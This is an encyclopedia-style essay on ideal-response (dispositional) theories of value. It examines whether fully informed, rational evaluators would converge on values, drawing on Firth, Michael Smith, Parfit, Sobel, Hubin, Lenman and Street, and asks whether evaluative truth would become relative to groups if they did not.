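# Would idealised evaluators agree on values, and are evaluative truths relative to groups if they would not?

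## Defining value by what ideal evaluators would favour

According to ideal-response theories, something is good or right because people would favour it if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. These theories belong to metaethics, which asks what evaluative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. They are also called dispositional or response-dependent theories, because they explain value by how people are disposed to respond. The approach goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith. Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt and David Lewis developed modern versions in the twentieth century.

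All of these versions involve an idealised evaluator, an actual or imagined person as they would be if they had all the relevant information and made no errors of reasoning. The ideal conditions are the information, reasoning, imagination and calm that a theorist requires before an evaluator's response counts. Philosophers have long disputed whether idealised evaluators would agree and, if they would not, whether things are good or bad only relative to some group of them.

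### The schema and its slots

Stripped of detail, the theories share one form:

x is valuable if and only if evaluators E would have response R to x under conditions C.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a restaurant's fish soup is good. The soup is x, the thing being evaluated. (In ethics, x might be an act, a character trait or a state of affairs.) E is the set of people whose reaction counts, say adults with a working sense of taste. R is the reaction that counts, here enjoying the soup, as opposed to admiring the chef or feeling full afterwards. C is the state the tasters have to be in. They should eat the soup hot, and they should not have a cold or have just brushed their teeth. A diner who dislikes the soup just after brushing her teeth has learned very little about whether it is good.

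Because the definition concerns what evaluators would favour, the soup can be good even if nobody ever tastes it under the right conditions. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, makes a comparison with colour. A red object may look orange in yellow light, but it is still red because it would look red to normal observers in good white light. Likewise, an act may seem hateful to biased or ignorant onlookers and still be right if impartial people who knew all the facts would favour it. The analogy is only partial, because nobody can see the colour of an object that does not exist, but a moral spectator needs only a full description of an act to judge it, even while somebody is still deciding whether to do it.

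Defining value by what evaluators would favour can also go wrong when their attention would change the thing they are evaluating. Harman imagines a red object that would turn green as soon as someone put it in good light, and a wrong act that would have had enough good effects to be right if impartial spectators had taken it up as an example. He suggests that the spectators should respond to the act as it actually was, ignoring any effects of their own attention, but he suspects that other versions of the problem would remain.

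Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, says that something of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. He lists questions this leaves open, including what attitude valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. Philosophers have answered the last question very differently. In 1944, C. D. Broad took the relevant evaluators to be any human beings who might contemplate the act, once free of ignorance and delusion. Michael Smith (2009), in *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value*, prefers a version in which a person who judges something desirable believes that she herself would want it if she were in a suitable state. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, proposes an observer who is informed, rational and benevolent, and who has the simplest psychology those traits allow.

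### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known way of filling the slots is Firth's, from his 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. Firth wanted to say what ethical statements mean. To call an act right, on his analysis, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer has six characteristics:

- The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
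- The observer is omnipercipient, which means able to imagine all of those facts vividly, including what the people involved feel.
- The observer is disinterested, with no personal stake in the matter and no favourites among the parties.
- The observer is dispassionate, and so free of emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred that fasten on particular people.
- The observer is consistent, and reacts in the same way whenever the same case comes up.
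- In every other respect the observer is a normal human being.

Firth drew on the ways people already choose and reject moral judges. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he remarks that people sometimes disqualify themselves from judging because they cannot properly imagine the facts, and that practical moralists have often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination. Someone can know that a stranger's child has died without picturing it as they would picture the death of a child in their own family. The observer must therefore be omnipercipient, able to imagine all the facts in this fuller way, as well as omniscient.

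Firth considered adding love and compassion to the ideal observer's traits but decided against it. He thought they help a judge only because knowledge and disinterestedness tend to accompany them, and the observer already has both. Later writers have sometimes missed this. Campbell points out that R. M. Hare cites Firth for an observer who is "equally benevolent" to everyone affected, though Firth did not make his observer benevolent.

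The restriction to non-ethical facts keeps the definition from being circular. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, points out that the theory has to be more informative than the claim that an act is right if and only if a being who knows all the moral facts would approve of it. Anyone could accept that claim without learning what makes an act right. So the observer starts with facts that a person can grasp without already knowing the moral status of anything, such as who did what, what it caused and how it felt, and the observer's moral verdict is the reaction to those facts.

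A theorist who requires an ideal evaluator to know only the relevant facts has to say which facts are relevant, and that can easily become a moral question. Requiring omniscience avoids this problem, though it may seem excessive, since a judge in a theft case hardly needs to know the geology of another planet. Brandt later proposed a non-circular definition of relevant information, which, as Campbell explains, would make omniscience unnecessary.

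Firth granted that any plausible description of his ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that this makes it unclear how human beings could know the observer's reactions. Kawall (2006) answers this kind of objection in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, arguing that people need only predict those reactions reliably, just as someone can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. Kawall adds that the theory is an account of what rightness is, and doesn't require anyone to imagine being omniscient when deciding what to do.

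Firth's definition refers to "any ideal observer", so he did not have to claim that such a being exists. The definition is hypothetical, like a statement about how any perfectly smooth ball would roll. The word "any" also lets the definition avoid referring to the speaker. Because it contains no "I", "we" or "here", two people who say "this is right" are talking about the same class of possible observers. If the sentence meant "I would approve of this if I were ideal", they would be talking about two different individuals.

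Firth's theory is a form of absolutism, the view that an evaluative claim has the same content and the same truth value whoever makes or assesses it. An absolutist can readily explain why people who disagree about euthanasia contradict each other, since one asserts what the other denies. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can account for genuine disagreement because it is absolute as well as dispositional.

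### Being wrong about value

If a thing is good because people favour it, it can seem that nobody could be mistaken about value, and that whatever a person or a society likes is good. Moral realists avoid this result by holding that there are moral truths which do not depend on anyone's attitudes, so people can be wrong about them. But realists must then explain what such truths are, how people find out about them, and why anyone should be moved by them.

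Idealisation is meant to allow for error without appealing to values independent of all responses. As Ben-Moshe describes the strategy, the responses of people under certain conditions constitute what is right, so actual people, who may not meet those conditions, can be in error individually or all together. Imagine a village that approves of burning witches because its people believe in witchcraft. If the villagers would stop approving on learning that there are no witches, then on an ideal-response theory their approval does not make the burning right. Lewis is willing to call his own theory subjective, since it analyses value in terms of attitudes, but he denies that whatever people think about value is automatically true.

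The strategy works only if the theorist can describe the ideal conditions without presupposing the answer. Ben-Moshe observes that it would be circular to define them as the conditions in which people get the right results. Critics find a subtler circularity in the demand for impartiality, which they take to be a moral ideal already. Taliaferro replies that philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is morally desirable at all, which is evidence that it is not obviously a moral ideal. This reply raises another problem, though, because anyone who does reject impartiality will want a different observer.

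A moral realist could accept the schema, on the ground that perfectly informed and impartial people would never fail to notice what is good. The evaluators would then track value that exists independently of their responses. On an ideal-response theory, their responses constitute value, much as the votes in a song contest make one song the winner. Kawall explains that, on this kind of theory, acts are right because ideal observers would approve of them, and the observers do not merely identify a rightness that the acts already have. Campbell builds this direction of explanation into the schema by writing "if and only if and because".

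Harman traces the distinction to Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether good actions are good because the gods love them or whether the gods love them because they are good. The two answers cannot both be true. If being good consists in being loved by the gods, and the gods love an action for its goodness, then they love it for being loved by them, which Harman calls perverse. Similarly, voters in a song contest cannot all choose a song because it is the winner. They need some other reason, such as the tune. The spectators in an ideal-response theory must likewise favour acts for some reason other than the acts' rightness, and the theorist has to say what it is. Hutcheson thought it was benevolence. In his view, people are built to like the happiness of others, so spectators approve of acts that make people happy, and those acts are right because spectators approve of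 them.

A realist who expects ideal evaluators to agree can say that they are all looking at the same thing, as competent surveyors are when they agree about the height of a hill. An ideal-response theorist cannot say this, because on that theory the evaluators' responses determine what is valuable. The theorist must instead explain any agreement by something the evaluators share, whether reason itself or a common human nature.

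### Where disagreement becomes a problem

Suppose the fish soup contains fresh coriander, which tastes of soap to some people however rested, attentive and well informed they are. The schema then gives no single answer to whether the soup is good, because slot E includes people who respond differently even in perfect conditions. The schema yields one set of values only if everyone who fills slot E would respond alike.

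Convergence is agreement in values among all the relevant evaluators once they are idealised. Radical disagreement is disagreement that would persist under ideal conditions. Many heated disputes are not radical. Two neighbours may quarrel over a new vaccine only because they have different beliefs about its side effects, and better information would end the quarrel. Their disagreement would be radical if they still differed over whether the state may compel people to take the vaccine even though both knew everything about it and its effects, had imagined all of it vividly, and had made no mistakes in reasoning.

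One response to radical disagreement is indexing, which makes the truth of an evaluative claim depend on, for example, a person or group, so the claim can be true for one and false for another. In the same way, "It is noon" can be true in Lisbon and false in Tokyo without anyone being mistaken. Indexing seems harmless for the soup, which is good for most diners and bad for those who taste soap.

Morality seems different. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston in which Lewis's paper first appeared, Michael Smith compares a dispute over whether Turner or Pollock is the better painter with one over the relative importance of justice and self-interest. People are fairly content to treat the first as a matter of taste, with each critic reporting how the paintings stand relative to his own sensibility. They strongly resist treating the second this way.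 When one person calls an act morally worthwhile and another denies it, people naturally conclude that at least one of the two is mistaken. Smith is describing how people think about morality, though, and he allows that they may be wrong to suppose there are any moral requirements.

Whether there is one standard or many has been a question since the theory began. Ben-Moshe finds it hard to tell from Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* whether all of humanity has one impartial spectator or each society has its own. Smith says that manners considered polite in Russia would be thought barbarous at the French court, and that a nation's manners on the whole suit its situation. But elsewhere he calls the spectator "the representative of mankind". Ben-Moshe proposes that each society forms a spectator who applies its standards fairly, and that a universal spectator then limits what those standards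 can permit, ruling out slavery and genocide, for instance.

Firth's definition requires unanimity. If one ideal observer would approve of an act and another would disapprove, then it is false that every ideal observer would approve of it and false that every one would disapprove. Philosophers still dispute whether such disagreement is possible. Taliaferro's survey cites a 1984 book by Thomas Carson as an ideal observer theory that allows it, and Taliaferro's own 1988 paper for the view that there is no reason to suppose it would occur. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories in general. If to be a value is to be disposed to draw a certain response from us, it is unclear what to say about something that would draw that response from only some of us.

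## Why fully informed reasoners might agree

Michael Smith gave the best-known argument for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that fully rational people would all come to want the same things, whatever they wanted to begin with. Derek Parfit, a moral realist, made a similar prediction about what people would believe. Whether either was right depends partly on what counts as agreement, because people can agree in one respect while differing in another.

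### What would count as agreement

Suppose Ann loves opera and Ben can't stand it. Idealised evaluators might all accept that Ann has a reason to buy a ticket for *Tosca* and that Ben has none. If they agreed in this way about everyone, they would agree about every claim of the form "person A has a reason to do O in circumstances C". But they could still want completely different things for themselves, as Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* A Humean, in Sobel's sense, thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person would want after deliberating well, and that different people may end up wanting different things. If everyone accepted the Humean view, they would agree about who had reason to do what, even if their desires diverged without limit.

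Smith had in mind agreement in desire, which Sobel shows is ambiguous, using the example of a cake. Two people who both want Ann to have the larger slice want the same outcome. If Ann and Ben each want the larger slice for themselves, they want different outcomes, but their desires have the same *de se* content, meaning content about oneself as oneself. Smith meant this second kind of agreement. If every rational person cared only about their own pleasure, their desires would converge in Smith's sense, even though they might want conflicting outcomes.

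A shared desire can also be more or less specific. Two people may both want to play the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they may share only a desire to listen to music. Sobel calls the more specific agreement thicker. Thin agreement is easy to find, since perhaps every rational person wants to live a good life, but it settles no moral disputes. A defender of convergence therefore has to say in advance how specific the shared desires will be. Otherwise he could answer every apparent counterexample by describing people's desires more vaguely. He also has to say how many of their desires people will share, and Sobel reads Smith as saying they will share all of them.

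Broad had asked only about human beings, but Smith required agreement among all possible rational beings. Smith (2024) explains why in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. Suppose that everyone who actually exists wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but only because they happened to be alike. Other possible people might all have wanted something else, and then different things would have been good. Sobel adds that if agreement among actual humans were enough, people could make themselves right by killing dissenters.

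An ideal-response theorist who defines value by human responses needs only humans to agree, whatever the cause. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, suggests that humans might converge because they start with similar desires or are naturally inclined to seek consensus. Such agreement would give the theorist a single set of values, but it would not help Smith, who wanted reason alone to produce it.

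### Tastes and ideals

Some people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and no amount of information or clear thinking seems likely to change that. Smith accepted this, but he counted people's preferences among their circumstances. He preferred beer to wine, but he could agree that if he had preferred wine, the very good wine at a local bar would have been a reason for him to go there. Beer drinkers and wine drinkers can both want to drink wine in any situation in which they prefer it, so their desires converge when preferences are treated as part of the situation.

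Sobel uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes, such as his dislike of spinach, and ideals, such as his opposition to cruelty, to work out what Smith's convergence would involve. Gibbard was willing to eat spinach if he came to like it, but he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be.

Everyone could agree by treating every preference as a taste. Rational people would then share the desire to satisfy whatever preferences they had, and would endorse their own cruelty whenever they wanted to be cruel. A Humean could accept that, so Smith, who called his theory anti-Humean, must have wanted something else. His theory requires rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to hold the same ideals.

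Smith needs fully rational people to agree about how to live as well as about morality, which is a lot to ask. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others treat clothes as a matter of taste. Someone may hold such an ideal without thinking that people who don't share it are immoral or irrational. Gibbard calls these ideals existential, because they amount to a choice about what kind of person to be. If fully rational people agreed about everything, either nobody would have existential ideals or reason would dictate them. Sobel does credit Smith with handling ordinary tastes as well as any Humean can.

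### How deliberation might bring desires together

Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes finding means to one's ends, imagining the options properly, and turning vague aims into definite ones, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening works out what would be entertaining. Smith added that the person must not be suffering from depression, apathy or anything similar, and must try to make her desires coherent and unified.

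None of these conditions specifies what a rational person has to want. As Hubin points out, Smith could easily have guaranteed some convergence by counting anyone who did not want suffering reduced as irrational. But Smith meant to explain value in terms of correct deliberation, so building values into that account of deliberation would have been circular.

Better information would end some disagreements, such as the neighbours' quarrel over the vaccine's side effects. Hubin thinks it can even change what people want for its own sake. A climber who discovers that her love of danger frightens her family may try to lose it. But she does so because she already cares about her family, and a climber who didn't could learn the same fact and go on climbing. So if people with different concerns would end up agreeing, it would have to be mainly because of the demand for coherence.

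Smith modelled this demand on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Hubin describes a case in which the method might work for desires. Two people want their friends to flourish and have no such wish for strangers. They look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, find none they are willing to assert, and end up wanting everyone to flourish.

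It is less clear why anyone ought to unify their desires like this. Hubin imagines someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. His desires would be more unified if he wanted all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake he is making. Hubin allows that coherence is more clearly a virtue in judgements about what is desirable. Smith thought it incoherent to believe that something is desirable and not want it, so if argument brought people to the same beliefs about what is desirable, their desires would come to agree too.

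Lo argues in *Value as Fully Rational Desire* that this connection makes Smith's theory empty. If fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, including beliefs about what is valuable, and they want exactly what they believe to be valuable, it follows trivially that they want exactly what is valuable. But the same reasoning works for any feature. If equally well-informed people wanted exactly what they believed Chairman Mao approved of, they would want exactly what he approved of, and we would learn nothing about value from that.

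Smith can escape Lo's objection if he denies that idealised people are guaranteed to have true beliefs about value. Hubin reads him this way, because the theory would otherwise be blatantly circular. Firth had restricted his observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts for the same reason. Without that guarantee, though, Smith needs another explanation of why people who start out with different desires would reach the same beliefs about value.

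Hubin doubts that he can find one. One person might want others to flourish, and another might want others to suffer and die, each for its own sake. Hubin sees no reason to think that they would ever converge, however long they deliberated and however well they organised their desires. Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, makes a similar point with the daleks, aliens in the BBC series *Doctor Who* who are brilliant logicians and chess players but care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone else. Lenman argues that anyone who expects reason to reform them faces a dilemma. If being rational means little more than being consistent, then daleks can be perfectly rational. If it means much more, then the definition probably already includes morality, and it is unsurprising that people who satisfy it agree about morality.

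Deliberation might even widen disagreements. In another of Hubin's examples, two people begin with a small disagreement about how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they learn the facts and try to make their desires cohere, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other comes to favour laissez-faire.

Hubin also thinks it almost certain that some people could make their desires coherent in two equally good ways, just as scientists can fit different theories to the same finite set of observations. Then there would be no fact about what such a person would want if she were fully rational, unless a quirk of her psychology settled it. Two people who started with identical desires could both deliberate faultlessly and end up with very different ones. This would be a problem even for a theorist who gave up on general agreement and defined each person's good by what that person would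 want under ideal conditions.

Hubin does not prove that any of this would happen. But Smith needs every possible reasoner to agree, so Hubin needs only one conceivable pair who would still disagree.

### Whether reasons require agreement

In 1994 Smith did more than predict convergence. He thought that the very concept of a normative reason requires it, so that if fully rational people would not converge, nobody has any normative reasons. (A normative reason is a consideration that justifies an action, as opposed to the mental state that causes it.)

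One of his arguments was that people who discuss reasons must be talking about the same thing. If my reasons depend on what I would want and yours on what you would want, then "there is a reason to do this" seems to mean one thing when I say it and another when you do. Sobel replies that two people can discuss the reasons of a third. On the Humean view, whether Ann has a reason to go to the opera depends on what Ann would want if she deliberated properly. That is a fact about Ann, and anyone can be right or wrong about it, just as they can about what red wine does to the body. Sobel grants that a Humean probably cannot make sense of reasons that apply to all rational beings as such. This is a large concession, since many people think moral reasons do apply to all rational beings as such.

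Lenman argues that people can disagree without expecting to converge. Smith had worried that, without convergence, his readers would not genuinely disagree with scalp-hunters. According to Lenman, they disagree about what should be done, even if no argument could settle the matter. An opponent can even admit that a scalp-hunter's values support his going on a scalp-hunting trip, just as the belief that 7 + 3 = 11 supports the belief that 7 + 3 is a prime number. In both cases the reasoning is fine, but the starting point is wrong.

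Smith also argued that if fully rational people did not converge, what each of them wanted would depend on what they happened to want at the start. He called that an entirely arbitrary matter, and he thought that arbitrariness tends to undermine a consideration's authority. Sobel distinguishes two readings of this claim. Smith might mean that people can't take their desires seriously once they see them as arbitrary, but plenty of sincere Humeans do. Or he might mean that arbitrary desires don't provide reasons, but Humeans deny this, so Smith cannot assert it without argument. Sobel also finds it hard to believe that, if rational people failed to converge, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream flavour they like over one that disgusts them.

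In Lenman's example, reason does not require Romeo to love Juliet, or to like girls at all. Pointing this out to him would not make him love her any less, and it would be odd to tell him that he therefore had no reason to climb to her balcony.

But Romeo doesn't think that everyone else should love Juliet, whereas people who condemn torture think that everyone should refrain from it, including those who enjoy it. Lenman's answer, which is close to Gibbard's account of ideals, is that people can condemn torture everywhere, even in imaginary worlds where nobody minds it, and still admit that they condemn it because of attitudes they might not have had. If he is right, a moral judgement can apply to everyone even if not everyone could be reasoned into accepting it. Smith thought such a judgement would look peculiar to the person making it, because she would know that in another possible world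 she makes the opposite judgement with equal confidence. Lenman replies that any outlook seems strange from a distant enough point of view.

Lenman also gives a reason not to want convergence too much. If every possible starting point leads to the same values, some reasoners will end up far from where they began, and we might be among them. A rationalist who insists that reason can settle the argument between humans and daleks can't promise that the daleks will lose. Lenman thinks that if the daleks won, people would decide they no longer cared what reason requires and would go on opposing extermination. Smith could reply that anyone really convinced by the argument would not react that way. But he would have to admit that, before hearing it, nobody knows whether they would welcome the values ideal reasoners agree on.

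### The record of past agreement

Smith also had some evidence for convergence. He observed that moral argument tends to bring people into agreement. He thought the best explanation was that they are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that people can know a priori, meaning by reflection alone. If argument already has this effect among imperfect people, it should bring ideal reasoners into full agreement.

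Smith gave three reasons to think that fully informed reasoners might agree. First, people notice their moral disagreements and overlook how much they agree about, including what they take for granted when they use words like "cruel" or "brave", which both describe and evaluate. Second, disputes that once seemed as hopeless as today's have ended, partly through argument. Third, some current disputes clearly persist because somebody is reasoning badly.

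Sobel does not think history supports Smith's conclusion. Much of the argument that has produced consensus contained errors of fact or logic. Often the losing side could not object, or shared the winners' moral education and vocabulary, or found a speaker persuasive for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the case. Agreement reached in these ways does not show what faultless reasoning would produce. The end of legal slavery supports Smith only to the extent that argument, rather than war and naval power, brought it about.

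Sobel objects in particular to Smith's appeal to a shared moral vocabulary. If two people both use "cruel" as a criticism, they already agree about a good deal, and argument may help them see it. But Smith needs argument to create agreement between people who start with no such common ground. He would need a series of cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel finds none in Smith's book. This criticism is less damaging to a theorist who predicts agreement only among humans, since all humans start with something in common. But that theorist would still have to separate the effects of good arguments from those of power and upbringing.

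Perhaps people have not yet had enough time to agree on values. Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that belief in God, or in many gods, had prevented people from reasoning freely about morality. A majority had openly stopped believing only very recently, so secular ethics was at an early stage, and nobody could yet predict whether its practitioners would all reach agreement, as mathematicians do. Smith said he substantially agreed with Parfit.

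Sobel points out that this undermines Smith's own evidence. Much past moral agreement relied on religious authority. If well-informed people would not base their morality on religion, that agreement is a poor guide to what they would think. Secular ethics is young, which may explain the lack of agreement so far but gives no reason to expect agreement later.

### Parfit's prediction about beliefs

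By the time of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit was willing to predict agreement in normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what people have reason to do, think or care about, and include moral beliefs. He called this prediction the Convergence Claim. According to *Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Vol. 2. Ch 34, “Agreement”* (2013), an outline for a presentation on the relevant chapter, Parfit predicts that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, shared the same normative concepts, understood the arguments and had thought about them carefully, and if nothing distorted their judgement.

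Parfit needed much less agreement than Smith did. He predicted agreement in belief, so it would not matter if two people both thought they ought to give to charity but only one of them wanted to. He treated the claim as empirical, so an imaginary exception such as a dalek would not refute it. He also allowed for human error and expected only that nearly everyone would have sufficiently similar beliefs, so a few real exceptions would not refute it either.

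Agreement also played a different role for Parfit, a realist who thought that people can recognise some normative truths by careful reflection, without perceiving them or deducing them from the meanings of words. His opponents objected that people would still disagree under ideal conditions, and that nobody could then be justified in trusting their own normative beliefs. Parfit answered this objection with the Convergence Claim.

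He supported it by explaining why people disagree now. Some have false factual or religious beliefs. Some are biased by self-interest, or don't want to lose face by admitting a mistake. People may apply the same principle differently in different societies, which might explain some of the differences in how they marry and bring up children. They may use "ought" in different senses without noticing, or agree that an act is wrong and argue only about why. Or they may agree that it is wrong to kill innocent people but argue about a borderline case, such as the status of a human embryo.

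Parfit also thought that some normative questions have no answer, and that comparisons between very different things are often imprecise (Parfit 2017, *Responses*). Suppose that a career as a cellist would be neither better nor worse for someone than a career as a chemist. If the two were exactly equal, a small rise in the chemist's salary would make chemistry the better choice. If they are only imprecisely equal, it may be that neither is better even after the rise. Idealised evaluators who refused to rank the two careers could therefore agree completely. This makes convergence easier, since they would not have to agree on a complete ranking.

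Parfit's main example of existing agreement was that suffering is bad for the person who suffers, and that undeserved suffering is also bad impersonally. Some philosophers, including the Stoics and Kant, appear to have denied this. Parfit thought that other commitments had distorted the Stoics' judgement, and that Kant meant only that pain is not *morally* bad. The outline's author suspects that the agreement is merely verbal. If "suffering" already means having very bad experiences, everyone will agree that it is bad for the sufferer, but they will have agreed on very little.

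A more general difficulty is how to recognise a distorting influence. Parfit has to identify distortions by how people reach their beliefs, because his claim would be trivial if he counted anyone who reached the wrong conclusion as biased. But he lists commitment to one's existing beliefs among the distortions, and the outline's author doubts that he can do so without begging the question. Someone who keeps a view out of stubbornness may behave exactly like someone who keeps it because she has seen that it is true. To tell them apart, Parfit might first have to decide whether the view is true.

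Chappell (2018), also a realist, asks in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* why it should matter whether anyone actually disagrees. If a coherent alternative to one's own morality is possible, it is not clear what new evidence one gets by meeting someone who believes it. Parfit replied that merely possible disagreement would be a much weaker challenge than deep disagreement between actual people in ideal conditions, but Chappell thinks he gave no argument for this. A reader commenting on Chappell's post supplied one. Unlike a merely imaginary opponent, actual humans who reason equally well and still disagree would be evidence that the human moral sense is unreliable, so everyone who relies on it would have reason to worry.

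This seems a reasonable defence of Parfit, who was using disagreement as evidence. Smith could not have used it, because on his theory the responses of all possible rational beings determine what is valuable, so a merely possible dissenter is as much of a problem for him as a real one.

### Smith's second attempt

Thirty years after the book, Smith agrees with his critics that its argument for convergence fails. He still thinks morality depends on what ideally rational agents would want, but he no longer thinks reflective equilibrium can lead them to agree, because its results are only as good as the premises people start with.

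Smith illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent philosophers, and each considers the other's premises carefully and finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. Smith can't identify the ideal reasoner as the one whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was trying to use the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that anything *is* desirable. In the book he had said that people who fail to converge are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he never explained how to identify those faults without assuming which conclusions are correct.

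Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent, a being that has desires and acts on beliefs about how to satisfy them. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A parasite lives off a host, so we can rank parasites by how well they do this without approving of them. Smith thinks we can rank agents in a similar way. The ideal agent does what she has most reason to do, and would still have managed to if things had gone differently.

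Smith then considers the best agent that a Humean can describe. She knows every means to her ends, and her desires are coherent. She also has the self-control to notice when she doesn't feel like doing what she has most reason to do and make herself want to, perhaps by pinching herself. But her success is still fragile. She may want different things later in life, and the Humean description allows her to ruin her chances of getting them. For example, a twenty-year-old who doesn't care what she will want at fifty may gamble away the money she will need then. Other people may also get in her way, unless they happen to want compatible things or are too weak or too distant to interfere.

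To make success more robust, Smith gives ideal agents two further desires. They want everyone to be able to acquire knowledge and satisfy their desires, and they want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability unless that person is interfering with others. An agent who lacks these desires is open to criticism as an agent. Having them is part of what makes an agent ideal, so all possible ideal agents share them. Smith concludes that everyone has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else they want.

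Smith now claims much less convergence than he did in 1994. Apart from the two shared desires, ideal agents may want anything and live in very different ways. He now says he was wrong to think that non-moral reasons cannot be arbitrary. This answers Sobel's complaint about ice cream and removes the need for everyone to share Gibbard's existential ideals.

The new argument does not start from anyone's moral convictions, so Shinger and Shcanlon could both consider it without first settling their dispute. Its success depends on the appeal to robustness. Ann and Ben each protect the other by desiring not to interfere. If Ben has this desire and Ann doesn't, Ann can still act on her own reasons as reliably as before, so it is hard to see why lacking it makes her a worse *agent*. Smith answers that ideal agents, by definition, live among other ideal agents, so the protection is mutual. Someone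 who thinks that the quality of an agent depends only on the agent herself is unlikely to accept that definition. Smith also compares his conception of an ideal agent only with the Humean's, and leaves the argument that it is the best one for another occasion.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not settle how much help people owe one another, or what to do when helping one person means interfering with another. Smith acknowledges this. He hopes that further reflection, starting from the two shared desires instead of people's existing moral convictions, will make the reasons more precise, but he expects that people will still have to agree on social rules to fill in much of the detail. Presumably two societies of ideal agents could then adopt different rules.

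### Rivals who share their values

The desire not to interfere that Smith attributes to ideal agents has *de se* content, since each agent wants that *she herself* does not interfere. Howard (2024) argues in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, which discusses the 1994 theory, that desires like this make it hard to say what ideal agents converge on.

Two runners who both want to win a race want the same thing in a sense, but only one of them can get what she wants. Ideal conditions would not change this, because a runner with all the relevant true beliefs still knows which runner she is. Perhaps, then, ideal agents converge by wanting the same events to happen. If it is desirable that the gymnast Simone Biles wins a gold medal, an ideal version of Biles and an ideal spectator will both want that victory, although only Biles will think of it as *my* victory.

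But Smith also believed in reasons that only one person has. In *The Moral Problem*, he described someone who saves one drowning child instead of two strangers and justifies the choice by saying that the child is his. Howard changes the case so that two parents each have a drowning child and there is only one life-preserver. Suppose that what is desirable is the same for everyone. If both rescues are equally desirable, neither parent has a special reason to save their own child. If one rescue is more desirable, the parent of the other child has no such reason.

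Howard proposes that aims, as well as events, can be good or bad. He prefers this to saying that each rescue is more desirable relative to one of the parents, because he wants to keep Smith's view that desirability is the same for everyone. Suppose a trick of the light makes a parent think that two children are drowning, her own and a stranger's, when there is only her own. "Saving my child" and "saving the stranger's child" would be the same rescue. Howard thinks the aim of saving my child is still more worth having, and that this is true absolutely, not just relative to the parent. But she is the only person who can have that aim, because nobody else can think of the child as *mine* and mean hers. Other parents have equally good aims of their own.

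Howard reports that his colleagues find it weird that the same rescue could be better under one description than under another. He replies that desires already work this way, since someone can want to meet Superman without wanting to meet Clark Kent. He adds that goodness may work this way too, if to be good is to be worth desiring. Anyone who accepts his proposal can say that the two parents on the beach agree completely about what is valuable, even though both will still reach for the life-preserver.

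## Why they might still disagree

Smith gave up his original case for agreement because he came to think that reflection is only as good as the premises people bring to it. The same worry applies to desires. If deliberation only corrects and extends what people already care about, two people who care about different things could both deliberate perfectly and still disagree. Disagreement might also arise because the order in which people learn things affects what they end up wanting, or because a theorist's definition of an ideal observer fits observers with quite different temperaments.

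### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that people's reasons depend on their own values, describes imaginary people who reason perfectly from bizarre starting points. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. One spends his life counting blades of grass. Another is Caligula, whom Gibbard modelled on the Roman emperor and who wants above all to torture people for fun. He knows all the facts, and nothing else he values counts against doing so.

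On Street's definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. Hopster's *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017) gives the example of Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. Laura cares about endangered species, so if she knew, she would see that she had made a mistake by her own standards. A diner who didn't care about endangered species could learn the same fact and order the tuna without making any mistake. Caligula is like the second diner, because he already knows that torture hurts and enjoys it for that reason.

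Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be fully coherent and have Caligula's values. Guardo contrasts Street with Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard, who think that some moral judgements withstand scrutiny from every standpoint. Korsgaard argued that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and that consistency then requires them to value everyone else's. Gibbard brought up Caligula when discussing her lectures. Caligula can admit that he values his own humanity but deny that this commits him to valuing anyone else's, just as a runner can want to win without wanting her rival to win. Korsgaard would have to show that this is contradictory, and it is not easy to see how it is.

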